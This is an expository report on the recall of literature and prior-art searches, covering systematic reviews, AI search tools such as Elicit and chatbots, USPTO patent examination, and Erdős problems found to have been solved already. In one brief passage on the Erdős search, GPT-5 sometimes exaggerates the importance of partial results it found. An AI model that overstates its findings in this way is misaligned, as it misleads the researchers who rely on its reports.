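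Reviews published in January 2018 had similar problems. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, checked PubMed queries from 137 reviews and found errors in 92.7%, including errors affecting recall in 78.1%. More than half left out synonyms, as the fish oil query would if it omitted "omega-3". Other errors came from misunderstanding how PubMed works. It normally looks up the subject heading that matches a search term, but not if the term ends in an asterisk. Adding an asterisk to widen a search can therefore cause it to miss papers.

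Franco, Garrote and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of problems in search strategies in Cochrane Reviews*, found design problems in 73% of 70 Cochrane reviews from 2015. They thought the problems were serious enough to affect recall and precision in about half of these, or roughly 39% of all the reviews. That is far fewer than in the 2006 study, but the two teams used different checklists. An error in a query also doesn't always make a search miss a study. Leaving out "omega-3", for example, makes no difference if the query includes "fish oil" and every relevant paper mentions it. Neither team counted how many eligible studies the reviews had missed, so their percentages can't be converted into recall.

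Readers often can't check a search for themselves. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, tried to repeat 453 database searches from 100 reviews. Because of missing information, they could compare results for only 88 searches. Of those, 47 came within 10% of the original number of results and 41 differed by more than 10%, including six that differed by more than 1,000%. The team could repeat every search for only one review.

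### Estimating the total from two searches

A searcher who wants to know the recall of a new search has no complete list to compare it with. The standard way to estimate what the search missed is to run two separate searches and see how much they overlap. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to count fish in the Limfjord in Denmark, and to Lincoln, who worked it out independently in 1930 to count waterfowl, apparently a rediscovery.

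If the first search finds *n*₁ works, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* works appear in both, the estimated total is:

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Suppose the first search finds 40 works and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant works, there are 50 in total, because 30 is 60% of 50. Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different works, or 92% of the total.

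The estimate is rough because these numbers are small. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) gives a small-sample version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, and a way to calculate the estimate's uncertainty. In this example, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 55 works, which would put recall at 83%. Webster and Kemp calculate that widely used estimates dating from 1951 are often too low.

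Spoor and colleagues tried the method on one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*. They searched MEDLINE for randomised trials published there between January 1984 and October 1994, and separately searched the journal by hand. From the overlap, they estimated that there were 160 trials in total, of which the two searches together had missed two. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (Kastner and colleagues, 2009) tested a similar estimate as a way to decide when to stop searching.

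The formula assumes that the searches miss works for unrelated reasons. This was plausible for *Diabetic Medicine*, where the MEDLINE search missed trials with poor indexing or unclear abstracts and the hand search missed trials through human error. Two keyword searches are more likely to miss the same works. In the example, suppose another 20 works describe the idea in words that neither searcher thought of. The searches still find 40 and 30 works, with 24 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 50. The true total is 70, which makes the combined recall 66% rather than the estimated 92%.

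The formula can also underestimate the total when every work can be found. Suppose there are 100 works, half of them easy to find and half hard, and two searches each find 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. On average, each search finds 50 works, with 34 in common. The formula estimates a total of about 74, so the 66 different works found appear to be 90% of the literature when they are 66%. Searches that tend to find different works cause the opposite error, because their small overlap makes the estimate too high.

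### Elicit against specialist searches

In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested Elicit, an AI research assistant built on a large language model that searches, reads and compares literature. In February and March 2025, they entered the questions from four reviews into the paid version, which searches more than 126 million papers in the Semantic Scholar database. For each question, Elicit selected 500 papers and screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted to match the original review's. The original review teams then helped them check the papers that Elicit had included but the reviews had not, and 11 of these qualified.

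| Review | Specialist recall | Elicit recall | Specialist precision | Elicit precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 96.6% | 27.6% | 14.7% | 42.1% |
| Physical activity schemes | 98.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 43.3% |
| Drugs in fertility treatment | 92.3% | 69.2% | 13.8% | 46.2% |
| Breast reconstruction | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.7% | 35.6% |
| Average | 94.5% | 39.5% | 7.6% | 41.8% |

Elicit's lead on precision comes from comparing its papers after screening with everything the specialists' queries returned before screening. Before screening, 115 of Elicit's 2,000 papers were known to be eligible, a precision of about 6%. Elicit's screening saves its users a lot of reading, but it also excluded 34 studies that the original reviews had included.

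Elicit had never selected another 91 papers. Semantic Scholar contained 76 of these, so most of these losses came from how Elicit searched, not from gaps in its database. Lau and Golder suspect that Elicit did best on fertility drugs because that question was more clearly defined than the public health ones.

The comparison also favours the specialists. Nearly all the studies on the answer list came from their own searches, so the specialists' recall could fall below 100% only if Elicit found something they had missed. Checking the specialists against Elicit's results alone is a stricter test. Elicit accepted 81 eligible studies across the four reviews, and the specialists had found 70 of them, or 86%. By the two-search formula, both searches may have missed about 20 more eligible studies. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few studies, and it will be too low if both kinds of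 search favour the same easily found papers.

Lau and Golder conclude that Elicit can't replace a specialist search but is a useful addition to one. They also object that users can't repeat Elicit's search because they can't see the query that produced its 500 papers. This criticism is fair, though Rethlefsen and colleagues found that published human searches often can't be repeated either.

### Chatbots and deep-research systems in 2026

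*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises 18 studies that compared AI search tools with searches designed by people, taken from a review of evidence up to October 2025. The AI tools had a median recall of 17%, but results varied between tools from 0% to 97%.

One reason for the range is that the tools do different jobs. Some use a language model only to write the Boolean query, which an ordinary database then runs. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a model wrote queries for 81 published reviews. Average recall was 62%. 35 of the queries found every study in the review, and 18 found none. Better instructions for identifying the PICO elements raised average recall to 87% and cut the number of queries that found none to three. A user with a new question would have no list of known studies to compare the results against,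 so even three failures in 81 are a reason to check the query.

Researchers have also put the question directly to chatbots. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (August 2026) compared the studies cited in 720 responses from three chatbots with those in Cochrane reviews.

| Model | Recall of Cochrane's studies | Overlap between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 63.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.0% | 0.61 |
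| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% | 0.56 |

The overlap is the number of Cochrane studies that two runs both found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. An overlap of 0.80 means asking ChatGPT again finds few additional studies. Assuming the averages apply to a typical question, a second run would raise recall from 63% to about 70%, compared with 86% if the two runs missed studies independently.

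These figures also show that the two-search formula can badly overestimate recall when both searches use the same tool, because the overlap then measures the tool's consistency. Applied to the overlap between two ChatGPT runs, the formula would estimate that each had found about 89% of the studies, when the true figure was 63%. For Gemini, it would estimate 72% instead of 17%.

Deep-research systems, which search repeatedly and read what they find before writing an answer, did worse on a broader task. *TaxoBench* (January 2026) tested whether seven of them could find the papers that experts had cited on a research topic. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9%. Three newer systems tested later found up to 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

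Part of this shortfall may come from the answer list. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (May 2026) argues that reference lists make a poor standard because authors also cite papers for reasons other than their topic, and a system that leaves those out hasn't missed any relevant work. The paper also describes a deep-research system that reads a whole manuscript, then repeatedly follows references outwards from its bibliography. The system's recall was about ten times that of a simple keyword search. Greenhalgh and Peacock's team also found more by following references than with their planned query.

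None of the 2026 tests compared these models with a new specialist search on the same questions, so ChatGPT's 63% is not comparable with the specialists' 94.5% in Lau and Golder's study. Testing on published reviews could also make a chatbot look better than it is, because a chatbot that finds the review online can copy its list of studies, which someone with a new idea would not have.

### Finding every study and finding one precedent

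A systematic reviewer wants every study on a defined question, while someone checking whether an idea is new needs only one earlier work that contains it. The second task is easier in some ways, because the searcher can stop at the first match and anyone can confirm it by reading the paper. For example, an AI system looking for a published solution to a mathematical problem can succeed even with poor recall if several works contain the solution.

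But if there is only one precedent, a search with Elicit's average recall has a 39.5% chance of finding it. The chance is probably lower in practice, because Lau and Golder gave Elicit clear medical questions with stated criteria. A person with a new idea may not know which field the precedent is in, what its author called the idea or when it appeared. They may also have no starting paper whose references they could follow. Screening is harder too, because a reader has to recognise the same idea in a different form, whereas a trial of fish oil usually mentions fish oil in its title or abstract.

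The review of healthcare innovations is therefore probably a better guide to novelty searches than the reviews of treatments. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of having a single precedent. If a search with 93.8% recall, the figure for Bramer's four databases, finds nothing, the chance that the precedent exists falls to about 6%. If the search had only a 30% chance of finding it, the share of sources that Greenhalgh and Peacock's planned search produced, the chance falls only to 41%. Ruling out a precedent is usually harder than completing a systematic review, though finding one can be quicker.

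The two-search formula doesn't help either if both searches find nothing, because it then divides zero by zero. The small-sample version estimates a total of zero with no margin of error, however poor the searches were. A searcher can at least check whether the query returns related papers they already know, but the query could still miss a precedent described in unfamiliar words.

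## Prior art missed in patent examination

An inventor states in writing exactly what is supposed to be new, and a full-time patent examiner searches for prior art that already contains it. If the examiner misses that prior art, the patent office may grant up to 20 years of exclusive rights over something that was already public. A competitor sued under the patent then has a good reason to search again. If the competitor wins, the court's decision usually names the prior art that defeated the patent.

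### Reading the claims

A patent application contains a description of the invention and a set of claims, which define the exclusive rights the applicant wants. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, describe how the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examines applications. A supervisor assigns each application, more or less at random, to one of eight to fifteen examiners who cover the same technology. The examiner reads the claims, searches for prior art beyond what the applicant has disclosed, and sends a letter accepting or rejecting the claims. The applicant can then argue for the claims or narrow them. An examiner spends 19 hours on average on the whole process.

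The burden of proof is on the office. An examiner who can't give a reason for refusing a patent has to grant it.

A patent claim can fail for two reasons that depend on prior art. It lacks *novelty* if a single earlier document or product contains every element of it. It is *obvious* if a skilled person could easily have reached the invention from the prior art, even if no single source contains all of it.

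For example, an applicant might claim an umbrella with a torch inside its hollow handle. If an old catalogue shows such an umbrella, the claim is not new. Suppose instead that one patent describes an umbrella with a hollow handle for storing pills, and another describes a walking stick with a torch in its handle. Neither contains everything in the claim, so the umbrella is new. The examiner can still reject it as obvious, but has to explain why a skilled person would have thought of moving the torch to the umbrella. The applicant might respond by adding a switch that turns on the torch when the umbrella opens, and the examiner would have to search for that too.

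Obviousness rejections usually take longer because the examiner has to find several pieces of prior art and justify combining them. If a search has an independent 60% chance of finding each of two documents, it has only a 36% chance of finding both. Other documents may support the same rejection, though, and an examiner can fill some gaps with what any skilled person would know.

Examiners object to most applications on the basis of prior art. Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. Examiners rejected at least one claim for lack of novelty in 56% of these applications and for obviousness in 72%. They eventually granted 68% of the applications. These figures don't measure how much of the relevant prior art examiners find, because they leave out whatever the examiners missed.

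### Eight hours of searching

The most detailed account of how examiners search is *Patent Office Should Strengthen Search Capabilities and Better Monitor Examiners' Work* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed a random sample of 3,336 examiners, and 80% replied. Those who did reported spending an average of eight hours per application searching for prior art.

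Two-thirds of the patent examiners surveyed said they had less time than they needed for a thorough search. Only 46% were moderately or very confident of finding the most relevant prior art in the time allowed. This rose to 69% when they included unpaid overtime, which 72% had worked in the previous six months. Confidence is a poor measure of how much relevant prior art examiners find, and those who want more time have a reason to say they need it. Their answers about where they searched are more informative.

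| Source | Examiners who always or often search it |
|---|---|
| US patents and applications | 99% |
| Foreign patents | 67% |
| Scientific articles or presentations | 41% |
| Industry material, such as manuals and company websites | 29% |
| Foreign-language material other than patents | 20% |
| Textbooks | 13% |

In biotechnology and organic chemistry, 81% of patent examiners always search scientific articles, compared with 6% in mechanical engineering. The lower rate may be reasonable if most mechanical inventions appear in patents and products, but an examiner who skips textbooks could miss something as well known as the trapezoidal rule.

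Vocabulary mismatch is a problem here too. Over a third of examiners often or always received applications that used technical terms in non-standard ways, and 81% said that this made searching harder. Three-quarters thought a tool that automatically searched for synonyms and related concepts would help. Examiners can't always use public search engines, because entering details of an unpublished application could breach confidentiality. Misclassification also sends some applications to the wrong specialists, and three-quarters of examiners had received misclassified applications at least sometimes in the previous quarter.

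The USPTO knew little about how much prior art its examiners missed. It had not defined what counted as a thorough search, and its auditors checked only about 400 searches a year, too few to compare one technology with another. Some of these audits included a fresh search for missed prior art. The office planned about 12,000 audits for 2016, but by the March 2016 draft of its new review form, it had dropped a question about whether the examiner's queries were likely to find relevant prior art.

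GAO returned to the subject in 2025 and held focus groups with nearly 50 examiners. According to IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025), the examiners overwhelmingly said that their appraisals still depended on how much work they completed, not on how thoroughly they searched. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Prioritizes Quantity Over Quality, Says GAO* (2025) notes that GAO had found the same emphasis in 2016. Focus groups can't show how common a view is, but these findings are consistent with the earlier survey. The office also had a backlog of more than 830,000 applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025), so spending more time on each one would have meant longer waits for the rest.

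### What happens when examiners have less time

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether time pressure changes examiners' decisions. The USPTO allows examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade, so the researchers could track the same examiners as their allotted hours fell. Their data covered about 9,000 examiners. The table gives the hours allowed per application in a complex field and a simple one, and how far an examiner's grant rate rose above its level at the GS-7 pay grade.

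| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 |

When Frakes and Wasserman controlled separately for years of experience, the total rise in the grant rate fell from 19 percentage points to 10.8. They estimated that halving an examiner's time raises the grant rate by 9 to 19 points. They also calculated that giving every examiner as many hours as a GS-7 would lower the office's overall grant rate by about 14 points.

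Growing experience doesn't seem to explain the rise. Grant rates jumped at promotions but eventually fell as examiners spent longer in the same grade. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate about seven percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. They may have been learning to write better rejections.

Looser supervision is harder to rule out, because the last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign off more of their own decisions. Those two promotions account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points in the version that controls for experience. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Another clue is that obviousness rejections, which take the most time, fell the most, while rejections of inventions as useless or of a kind that nobody can patent, which don't require prior art, did not fall.

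The evidence that examiners searched less is weaker. Frakes and Wasserman measured the share of prior art listed on each granted patent that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. This share averaged 54.5% and fell by four percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Obviousness rejections as a share of all rejections averaged 45% and fell by 4.4 points. Both changes are in the expected direction but small compared with the rise in grants. The first measure also covers only successful applications.

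To call the extra patents invalid, Frakes and Wasserman have to assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average. If junior examiners are too strict, some of the extra grants correct their mistakes. As a check, they looked at patent renewals. Owners were 22 percentage points less likely to renew patents granted by GS-14 examiners than those granted by GS-7 examiners after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight.

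This suggests that the later patents were less valuable, but a new invention can still be worthless. The eight-year difference is also too large for the extra patents to explain. If GS-14 examiners grant about 75% of applications, the extra 19 points account for about a quarter of their patents. Even if owners abandoned all of those, the renewal rate would fall by at most about 25 points. Something else must have differed between the two groups of patents.

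### The prior art that defeated patents in court

Court decisions are a more direct test of whether a patent was valid. *Prior Art in the District Court* (Yelderman, 2020) covers every US district court decision between January 2011 and June 2017 that invalidated a patent claim. These decisions included 3,320 "invalidation events" involving prior art, which affected 390 patents. An event is one claim defeated on one legal ground by one set of references, so a claim that a court found both old and obvious counts twice. Yelderman could identify the prior art in 91% of events and found 817 different references. Novelty and obviousness each accounted for about half the events.

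| Prior art the court relied on | Novelty events | Obviousness events |
|---|---|---|
| US patents and applications | 19% | 63% |
| Foreign patents and applications | 10% | 20% |
| Printed publications | 13% | 34% |
| Activities, such as earlier sales or uses | 52% | 28% |
| Unknown | 6% | 8% |

The obviousness column adds up to more than 100% because courts often combined several kinds of prior art.

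Regularly published books and journals accounted for only about 7% of the claims defeated for lack of novelty. The most common cause was an activity, such as a sale, and in more than half of those cases the patent owner or the company being sued had carried it out. Examiners are unlikely to find an old sale in a database, but the people who made it may remember it.

Some of the prior art was secret when the inventor applied, so no search by the inventor could have found it. A US patent application counts as prior art from the day it is filed, but the patent office normally keeps it confidential for 18 months. In roughly 7–13% of novelty events and 18–35% of obviousness events, courts relied on applications that were still secret then.

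Yelderman then checked whether the examiner had known about the prior art, by comparing the court's references with those listed on the patent.

| What the examiner was missing | Novelty events | Obviousness events |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the patent already listed every reference | 30% | 14% |
| Only patents, books or journals | 15–16% | 45–51% |
| At least one activity or unconventional publication | 54–55% | 35–41% |

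The first row covers cases where the search succeeded but the patent was still granted. These cases make up about two-thirds of the novelty events that better examination could have prevented, but less than a quarter of the obviousness events. When an earlier US patent defeated a claim for lack of novelty, the later patent already listed the earlier one 66% of the time. Examiners may not have had time to study all the listed references. In GAO's survey, 82% of examiners said they at least sometimes received applications with too many references, and applicants generally don't have to say which ones matter.

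Even perfectly searching and reading the world's patents, books and journals would have prevented only 52–55% of the events. Yelderman used this limit to judge two predictions of how much doubling examination time would reduce patent litigation. The law professor Mark Lemley had assumed 10%, which seems too low because examiners already had all the prior art they needed in more than 10% of cases. Frakes and Wasserman later predicted 44%, which Yelderman considers optimistic because it is so close to the limit.

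Lemley used his figure to argue that thorough examination is a poor use of money, since most patents never matter to anyone. Yelderman estimates that the parties spent roughly $1 million for each claim that courts invalidated on prior art. But the office received about 3,000 applications for every patent that courts invalidated. Spending ten more hours on each application would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one examiner's work, per invalidated patent.

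### Which patents get challenged

Yelderman warns against applying these percentages to patents in general. Owners take few patents to court, and most disputes settle before a judge or jury decides whether the patent is valid. Suppose that 1,000 disputed patents are invalid, half because of an earlier patent and half because of an earlier sale. Disputes over earlier patents often have a clear answer, so suppose also that the parties settle 90% of those, but only 50% of the disputes over sales. Courts will then decide 50 cases about earlier patents and 250 about sales, and sales will appear to be the reason five times as often, although the two are equally common.

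Courts presume that a patent is valid, and prior art that the patent office never considered can carry more weight in a challenge. Challengers may therefore choose a newly found document even when one that the examiner had seen would be enough. If so, the 30% and 14% figures understate the share of these claims that examiners had enough evidence to refuse.

The patent office's own study of overturned patents has the same weakness. Since 2012, challengers have been able to contest patents before a board within the office. In the main type of case, they can rely only on patents and printed publications, so hidden sales can't explain what examiners missed in these cases. Patent Progress, a blog that favors a strong board, quotes GAO's 2025 report on the study's main finding. When the board overturned a patent, "in most instances the examiner had not seen the prior art".

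Challengers can spend more time searching than examiners can. The post's author, who used to be in private practice, recalls that attorneys often spent 50 to 100 hours or more reviewing prior art for a single challenge. A search that long will probably find documents that an eight-hour search would not, so these misses don't necessarily mean the examiner was careless.

### Whether examiners recognise weak applications

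Examiners may also grant some patents that they believe to be invalid. Lei and Wright (2009), in *Why Weak Patents?*, looked for signs of this in US patents filed between 1990 and 1995 whose owners had also applied to the European Patent Office. They used language-processing software to find earlier patents that resembled each US patent but that it did not cite. They treated these as missed, and calculated:

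**share missed = missed / (missed + cited)**

If a patent cites eight earlier patents and the software finds two more, the share missed is 20%. If another cites four and the software finds six more, the share is 60%. If examiners searched every application with the same limited effort, we would expect the second patent to be weaker, because they would have missed more of the prior art that might invalidate it.

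Lei and Wright found that US patents with a higher share of missed prior art were more likely to succeed in Europe, even among patents that the same US examiner had handled in the same technology and year. They argue that examiners can tell which applications are weak and search harder for prior art against them, because they need that evidence to reject them. In their account, examiners eventually give in when applicants keep arguing. Almost 35% of the US patents in the sample failed in Europe.

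Lei and Wright blame weak patents mainly on rules and incentives that favour applicants, rather than on examiners' lack of time. They argue that the patent office could refuse many more of these patents with its existing staff if it made rejections easier.

Their measure has problems. Software can find a patent with similar wording that has no bearing on whether the later one is valid. An application in a crowded field may also be weak and have many precedents that are easy to find, so the examiner could find a high share of them without extra effort. Comparing patents within one technology reduces this problem but may not remove it. European failures also include applications that the applicant withdrew, possibly for commercial reasons, though the pattern was similar without them.

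Frakes and Wasserman's study is the better test of whether time matters, because it observed the same examiners with more and less time. But examiners could spend most of their time on weak applications and still have too little. The burden of proof also helps to explain both results, because an examiner who lacks the time or patience to justify a rejection has to grant the patent. Yelderman's data show that many patents were granted even though the prior art that later defeated them was already on the list, but they don't show whether the examiner had misread it or given in.

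### The AI search pilot

In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot that gave some applicants the results of an AI search before an examiner saw their application. The USPTO says the tool lists up to ten documents in order of relevance. Applicants don't have to respond, but they can narrow their claims, delay the examination, or abandon the application and get some of their fees back.

The office trained the tool on patent texts, classifications and citations, along with people's ratings of how similar documents were. The tool searches US patents, US applications and publications from foreign patent offices, so it can't find an old sale, a product manual or a journal article. In Yelderman's court cases, patents and applications accounted for only 29% of novelty events, although they mattered much more for obviousness.

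Few applicants asked to take part at first. The office had wanted at least 1,600 applications by 20 April 2026. It then doubled the target to 3,200, extended the deadline to 1 June and dropped the $450 fee. Borella, writing about the extension on the blog Patent Docs, reported that the office had received only 169 requests and approved 76.

Borella also heard that the USPTO's director had told a conference the tool searched only the description of the invention, and that a new version would search the claims. According to the office's guidance, the tool already uses the claims. Which part it searches matters because the claims define what has to be new. For the umbrella, a search based on a long description of its fabric and frame might return ten other umbrellas and miss the walking stick with a torch.

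The pilot has now closed. The office's evaluation plan covers how applicants respond, whether they find the results useful and whether the system could handle more applications, but it does not mention measuring recall. The office could do so simply by running the tool on applications for patents that courts later invalidated because of an earlier patent, and counting how often the earlier patent appears among the ten results. Patent Progress quotes GAO's 2025 report, which came out before the pilot, as finding that the AI tools then available to examiners "prolong examination time and are not yet useful".

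### What journals could borrow

A journal could probably copy written claims more easily than any other part of this system. An author could list the elements of the new result in a sentence or two, and a reviewer could check them one by one against an earlier paper. Most mathematicians would have recognised Tai's method from such a list.

The USPTO pays examiners to spend hours searching on each application, yet fewer than half of them were confident of the results. Journal reviewers often judge novelty without searching at all, and paying people to search would cost more. Patents list the references that the office considered, so Yelderman could separate cases where examiners missed a reference from cases where they had it but misread it. Most journals keep their reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened with a paper like Tai's.

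Journals would find it hardest to recruit adversaries. Lei and Wright recount that the maker of the BlackBerry phone paid $612 million to settle a patent suit, although the patent office had indicated the patents were probably invalid. With that much at stake, a company can justify paying for months of searching. Nobody stands to gain nearly as much by showing that a journal article repeats an earlier one. But adversaries examine only the patents worth fighting over. The USPTO grants about 1,500 patents for every one that a court invalidates, and for most of the others, nobody has had a reason to look for prior art the examiner missed.

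## Erdős problems listed as open that had already been solved

Hardly anyone gets paid to find old solutions to mathematical problems, but anyone can report one on a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed over a thousand problems. Some became central to their fields, and others were almost forgotten. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, had trouble keeping track of which ones had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine, he began listing the problems for his own use in early 2023 and put the list online, half expecting that nobody else would visit.

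Each problem on Bloom's site has a number, a status and a discussion thread. On 31 October 2025 the site had 1,105 problems and listed 685 of them as open.

### What "open" meant

Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain that listing a problem as "open" roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. Nobody knew how likely such a search was to find a solution that had been published.

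Erdős's problems are especially hard to search for because he scattered them across many papers, and the solutions are just as scattered. No paper from before 2024 uses the site's problem numbers, so searching for those numbers won't find older solutions. Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University, who co-wrote this part of the paper, spent some time on problem #490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students. He eventually found that it had been solved in a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title that could describe hundreds of other papers.

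Erdős also missed existing answers to his own questions. In 1980 he and Ronald Graham published the question that is now #333, although the answer follows almost immediately from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman had published in 1977. For #707, the mathematician Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős asked the question, so a search for papers that cite the question would not find Hall's.

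### GPT-5's literature search

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site one evening in October 2025. He gave GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest public model, a screenshot of problem #339 and asked for a solution.

The problem concerns additive bases. A set of whole numbers is an additive basis of order *r* if every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most *r* of its members. The square numbers are a basis of order four, because every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Erdős and Graham asked whether the numbers that are sums of exactly *r* different members of a basis of order *r* always form a positive share of all whole numbers.

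They asked this question in a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and has about 700 citations, so anyone checking the papers that cite it would have had to work out which ones dealt with this question. People had already discussed the problem on the site without finding a solution, but GPT-5 Pro found one on the first attempt.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of every problem listed as open and told it to search for a solution or partial progress, regardless of what the site said. GPT-5 also filtered the responses, and Sawhney and Sellke checked the references. They found published solutions to 10 problems and noteworthy partial results on 10 more. They saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes exaggerated the importance of a partial result. They don't report how many suggestions they rejected, so the precision of the search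 is unknown.

Mathematicians normally look for an existing solution by following references or guessing keywords. Giving the model the whole problem statement avoids the guessing, which matters most when the solution uses different vocabulary. Problem #515, for example, concerns an integral along a path for an entire function, a kind of function defined over all the complex numbers. A 1984 paper contains the answer but mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, because it deals with the more general class of subharmonic functions. Anyone who knows the standard link between the two classes can see that the theorem settles the question, but a search for "entire function" and the integral would probably miss the paper.

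Other solutions were easy to overlook even for someone who had the right paper. Christian Pommerenke answered #1043 in 1961 in a short comment between two theorems, relying on an earlier paper of his in German. The review of the 1961 paper in mathematicians' main bibliographic database did not mention this answer. GPT-5 found the comment, then translated and explained the German proofs so that people could check them.

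OpenAI staff first announced the results on social media as solutions to previously unsolved problems, and many people took this to mean that GPT-5 had proved them. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. Bubeck and colleagues classify the ten solutions as literature search and report separately on #848, where GPT-5 contributed an idea to a new proof. Finding the old papers was useful because mathematicians could stop working on ten problems, but it was evidence of GPT-5's ability to search the literature rather than to prove theorems.

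### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

Two months later, a team led from Google DeepMind tried to solve the problems rather than look them up. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran Aletheia, an AI research agent, on the 700 problems the site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote answers and used a second AI component to discard those that looked wrong, and mathematicians graded the rest.

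| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted, 2–9 December 2025 | 700 |
| Answers that the AI checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 |

Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Some problems had lost a condition when someone copied them, and Aletheia did not have the site's list of conventions for ambiguous terms. The site had copied Problem #75 accurately from a 1995 paper, but Erdős had misstated the problem there, and the team learned this only by asking outside specialists.

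In the first version of the paper, the team classed five of the 13 answers as new and eight as already in the literature. In the revised version of 5 February 2026, they counted four new answers and nine already in the literature.

| Class in the revised version | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution | #652, #1051 |
| New solution to one part of the problem | #654, #1040 |
| Aletheia solved it, and people later found an earlier solution | #397, #659, #935, #1089 |
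| Aletheia found the earlier solution itself | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 |

The team had earlier counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after publication. None of these reductions came from an error in a proof. Feng and colleagues report that they spent the most time looking for earlier solutions and working out whether an answer addressed the intended problem.

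It is not very surprising that some problems listed as open had already been solved. A reader can check a proof using only the proof and the results it cites, but checking that it is new means comparing it with everything else anyone has published. Checking proofs was not entirely straightforward either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to #1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one step was too vague, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

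### How problem #935 lost its place

The change between the two versions concerns the *powerful part* of a number, which keeps only the prime factors that occur more than once. For example, 8 × 9 × 10 = 720 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5, so its powerful part is 2⁴ × 3² = 144, which is 2.25 times the square of 8, the first number in the product. One part of problem #935 asks whether, for products of three or more consecutive numbers, the ratio of the powerful part to the square of the first number can be arbitrarily large.

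Aletheia proved that it can, using solutions of the equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1. If *n* = 8*y*², then *n* + 1 = *x*², so both numbers equal their own powerful parts and their product already exceeds *n*². Aletheia showed that *n* + 2 could also be made divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime.

After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to the site the problems came from, pointed out that problem #367 on the site contains almost the same question. Van Doorn had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, 12 days before Aletheia's run began.

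*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of AI in mathematics, still gives the first figures, five new solutions and eight old ones, rather than the revised figures.

### What the October search missed

The December results also allow a rough check on GPT-5's literature search, which was meant to cover every problem listed as open. Eight of the nine old solutions in the revised table (all except the one to #935) date from before October. If all eight problems were on the list at the time of the search, GPT-5 had found 10 of 18, a recall of 56%. The true recall would be higher if some of them were added to the list after the search, and lower if there are old solutions that nobody has found yet. The precedent for #659 is also debatable, because it is a 2014 blog post that gives essentially the same result but leaves out one case.

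The formula that estimates a total from the overlap between two searches doesn't work here. Bloom's site stops listing a problem as open once somebody finds a solution, so the December run could not have found the same ten, and the overlap had to be zero.

Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao had meanwhile begun posting notes on the site when AI models searched for a solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a note a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. The strength of this evidence depends on the problem. If half of a group of neglected problems have published solutions, and a search finds 56% of those solutions, about 31% of the problems for which it finds nothing will still have a published solution.

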